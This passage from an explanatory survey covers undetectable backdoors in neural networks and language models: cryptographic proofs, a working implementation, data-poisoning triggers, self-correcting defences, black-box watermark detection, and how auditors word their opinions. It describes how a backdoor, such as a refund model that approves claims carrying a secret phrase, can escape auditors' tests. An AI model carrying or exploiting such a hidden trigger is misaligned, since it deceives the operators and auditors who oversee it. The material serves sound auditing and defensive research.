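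The theorem requires a random first layer that training does not change, and later layers that neither magnify nor shrink differences greatly. The total variation distance between honest and backdoored models shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{m/n}$ for $n$ inputs and $m$ outputs of the first layer. The demonstration network, which compared pictures of clothing, had 784 inputs and 256 outputs. That gives 0.57 before any constants, so the theorem guarantees little at that size. Bogdanov and colleagues leave the exact figure to future work.

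They also planted stronger backdoors in single layers with 100 inputs. The secret pattern changed the layer's output by less than a billionth, while the best pattern found by three search methods changed it by 0.03. The theorem doesn't cover backdoors this strong. They may still be undetectable to any efficient test, but nobody has proved it.

### Building one with ordinary software

Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the random-features backdoor to check whether it requires specialist tools. They used Python with two standard numerical libraries and no cryptographic software. In a test with 64 inputs, the backdoored model was right 68.8% of the time, compared with 68.4% for a clean one. Adding the key changed 87% of the backdoored model's answers at first, and over 99% after they adjusted a setting.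 A random fake key changed about half.

Three tests of the weights and three of the model's behaviour found no sign of tampering, but this is limited evidence. Collins and colleagues also compared two clean models and again found no difference, which suggests that the tests produce few false positives but doesn't show that they would detect a backdoor. The secret direction involved at most 40 inputs, and nobody has established that the underlying problem is hard at that size. A problem can be hard in general but easy in small cases, as factoring is for small numbers.

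They point out that the backdoor might be detectable from logs even if it isn't detectable from the weights. Because the owner adds the same key each time, the same change could recur across many unrelated requests. They did not test this idea or check whether the backdoor survives further training.

### How far the proofs reach

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extends the white-box result to deep networks and, in theory, to language models. The extension assumes that the maker passes every model, with or without a backdoor, through *indistinguishability obfuscation*, which cryptographically rewrites a program so that its workings are unreadable. This method remains far from practical, and an auditor could refuse to accept an obfuscated refund model.

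| Backdoor | What the tester may see | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Answers to her queries | Any classifier | One-way functions exist |
| Random features | All weights and training data | One layer of random cosines | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| Obfuscated network | All weights | Models that went through obfuscation | Secure obfuscation and one-way functions exist |
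| Cancelling pattern | All weights | Networks with a fixed random first layer and restricted later layers | None for hiding the backdoor, but lattice problems must be hard for outsiders to be unable to find a pattern |

Two groups have extended work on undetectable backdoors towards modern image classifiers. Eggen and colleagues only conjecture that their backdoor is undetectable. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) gives a proof, but its proof compares the backdoored model with a copy of the original that has noise added to its weights.

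None of the white-box proofs covers a language model trained in the usual way, where training changes the weights in every layer. The result on signature-based backdoors is closer to practice because it applies to classifiers, including a language model that approves or refuses refunds. An auditor who can only send claims to that model can't rule out a signature-based backdoor, however many claims she sends.

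### Backdoors planted through training data

Most known backdoors in language models come from *poisoned* training data, in which examples containing the trigger are labelled with the attacker's desired answer. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that these backdoors can't have the same cryptographic protection. If training on 10,000 labelled examples teaches a model to recognise triggers, anyone with 10,000 such examples can train another model to recognise them in the same way.

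Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, the model had to multiply the numbers by 16 secret weights, add up the products, divide by 1,024 and check whether the remainder was at least 512. The attacker and the defender each had 10,000 triggers to learn from. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

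| Rule | Attacker's accuracy on new lists | Defender's accuracy on new lists |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86% to 94% | 85% to 93% |
| Sixteen secret weights | 50% to 51% | 48% to 51% |

On the hard rule, the attacker's models got 82% to 87% of their training examples right, so they had memorised many of them without learning the rule.

The argument is convincing, but it depends on the defender already having examples of the trigger. Suppose poisoned data taught the refund model to approve any claim containing a secret phrase. An auditor who has several such claims from an incident can learn the rule with little effort, but one who has none must first find the phrase. Kaneko tried to get examples with a tool that reconstructs triggers from a model's weights. This worked when the trigger required up to eight separate strings but usually failed with ten. The result also doesn't cover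 backdoors that someone writes directly into the weights or plants through the random draws in training.

### Defences that don't require detection

Some methods remove any backdoor a model may have without first checking for one. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to people washing their hands without checking them for germs.

The idea comes from programs that correct themselves. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, and gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To add 20 and 30, the user picks a random number, say 57, and runs the program on 20 + 57 and 30 − 57. It returns 77 and 73. She then uses it to add those and gets 50. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, so if she repeats this 101 times with new random numbers, the most common result is right about 99% of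 the time, even if she doesn't know which inputs the program gets wrong.

For a model, the defence depends on the task having a simple structure. Suppose the correct score is close to a linear function of the inputs, and an attacker may have tampered with the model's answer for one claim. The defence picks two random points on a line through that claim and asks the model about those instead. If the scores are 40 at two steps away and 60 at four steps away, the line gives 20 for the claim. Repeating this and taking the median protects against occasional bad answers. The points must be spread over all possible inputs so that a backdoor affecting few inputs rarely affects them.

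This works even against undetectable backdoors, because it relies on the task rather than the honesty of the model's maker. But the basic version magnifies small errors in proportion to the number of inputs. The proofs cover linear and polynomial functions and some yes-or-no rules, such as shallow decision trees. A refund amount calculated from a price and a date might qualify, but a judgement about a customer's written explanation probably wouldn't. Nobody has shown how to do this for language models in general.

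Other ways of cleaning a model give weaker guarantees. Randomised smoothing, which adds noise to the input, fails if the attacker has corrupted all the nearby inputs. Further training may not help, since Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can rebuild any network so that ordinary training steps leave it unchanged.

The operator can also control the random draws used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client supply the random numbers, that several parties generate them together, or that the trainer prove it drew them properly. A commitment, like the one for refund reviews, can stop a party from changing its contribution later. These measures block the random-features backdoor, which needs tampered draws. They work best when the client specifies the data and the algorithm and buys only computing power. If the trainer also chooses the data or designs the network,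 it has other ways to plant a backdoor.

### Watermarks as a harmless test case

Text watermarks also use a secret key to steer a model's choices, so they are a safe way to find out how well outsiders can detect keyed sampling. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) presents tests for the three common families of watermark, using only a model's answers.

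A *red-green* watermark uses the key and the last few tokens to mark part of the vocabulary as green, then raises the scores of green tokens. If a green word and a red word would otherwise be equally likely, raising the green word's score by 2 at temperature 1 makes the model choose it over the red one 88% of the time. In the test, the model completes a sentence with one of four fruits. Each sentence starts with one of ten openings, such as "I bought", followed by one of nine digits repeated several times. With a watermark, the preferred fruit changes with the digit in much the same way whatever the opening, because only the last few tokens affect which words are green. A permutation test is then used to check whether the pattern could be due to chance.

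A *fixed-sampling* watermark replaces the sampler's random numbers with a secret list and starts each answer at a random place in it, so a prompt can produce at most one answer per starting place. Sending the same prompt 1,000 times should give about 251 different answers if the list has 256 starting places, and about 791 if it has 2,048. An unwatermarked model should give nearly 1,000 if the answers are long enough.

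A *cache-augmented* watermark steers a choice only when the preceding tokens are new to the system, and samples normally when they come up again. To test for one, the model is asked to repeat a random string and then choose between two fruits. The test compares 75 choices made after the system has seen the string with 75 made after its memory is cleared.

| Watermark | Answers used | Typical p-value | Cost |
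|---|---|---|---|
| Red-green | about 9,000 | 0.02 or lower | under $3 |
| Fixed-sampling | 1,000 | 0.000002 or lower | under $0.30 |
| Cache-augmented | 150 | 0.02 or lower | under $0.10 |

The p-values are medians over 100 repetitions on three open models, so individual runs could give weaker evidence. In the same experiments, no test had a median p-value below 0.05 on an unwatermarked model or on another family's watermark. The tests found no evidence of a watermark in GPT-4, Claude 3 or Gemini 1.0 Pro, but Gloaguen and colleagues rightly draw no conclusion about whether those models had one.

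*Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) examines a watermark that Anthropic had announced. The company said that its models released after August 2, 2026 carry a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, but it did not disclose the settings. The study found that the strength of the watermark, not the number of samples, limits what a published test can detect. Checking for other possible signs requires a copy of the model without the watermark, which an outside auditor doesn't have.

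A watermarking scheme that Miranda Christ and colleagues published in 2024 should escape all such tests. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) reports that nobody without the key can efficiently tell the scheme's output from ordinary text, provided one-way functions exist. The scheme samples normally until the answer contains enough unpredictable words. It then feeds those words and the key into a function whose outputs look random, and uses these outputs in place of the sampler's random numbers. The same sequence of words almost never recurs, so a test is very unlikely to find repeated numbers. An efficient test that detected the watermark without the key could also tell the function's outputs from true randomness, which is impossible if the assumption about one-way functions holds.

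Gloaguen and colleagues consider this scheme impractical for now. When they added a similar idea to another watermark, that watermark became harder to detect but also weaker. Still, ordinary samplers already use pseudorandom numbers, so keyed sampling can look exactly like normal operation. Replay would give an auditor a better chance, because the logged seed would not reproduce the recorded tokens.

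### Wording an audit opinion

Some keys leave statistical traces, such as a dependence on account numbers or answers that repeat too often. More testing makes these traces easier to find, within the limits of sample size. But a valid signature or a well-designed watermark may leave no trace that a feasible test could find, even with a larger sample.

An audit opinion should therefore describe what the auditor tested and what access she had, and should not certify that nothing is hidden.

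| Too strong | Supportable, if the tests bear it out |
|---|---|
| The model has no backdoor. | We found no backdoor. Our tests could not have found one that opens only to a secret input. |
| Reviews are random. | The review rate was within tolerance, and we found no dependence on the fields listed. |
| The weights are clean. | We found no sign of tampering in the weights, but could not verify the random numbers used in training. |

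The auditor can make stronger statements about what the operator controls than about what she has only tested. If trusted code both draws the random number for each refund claim and sends the selected claims to review, she can state that no key inside the model determines which claims that draw selects. This is true even if the model contains an undetectable backdoor.
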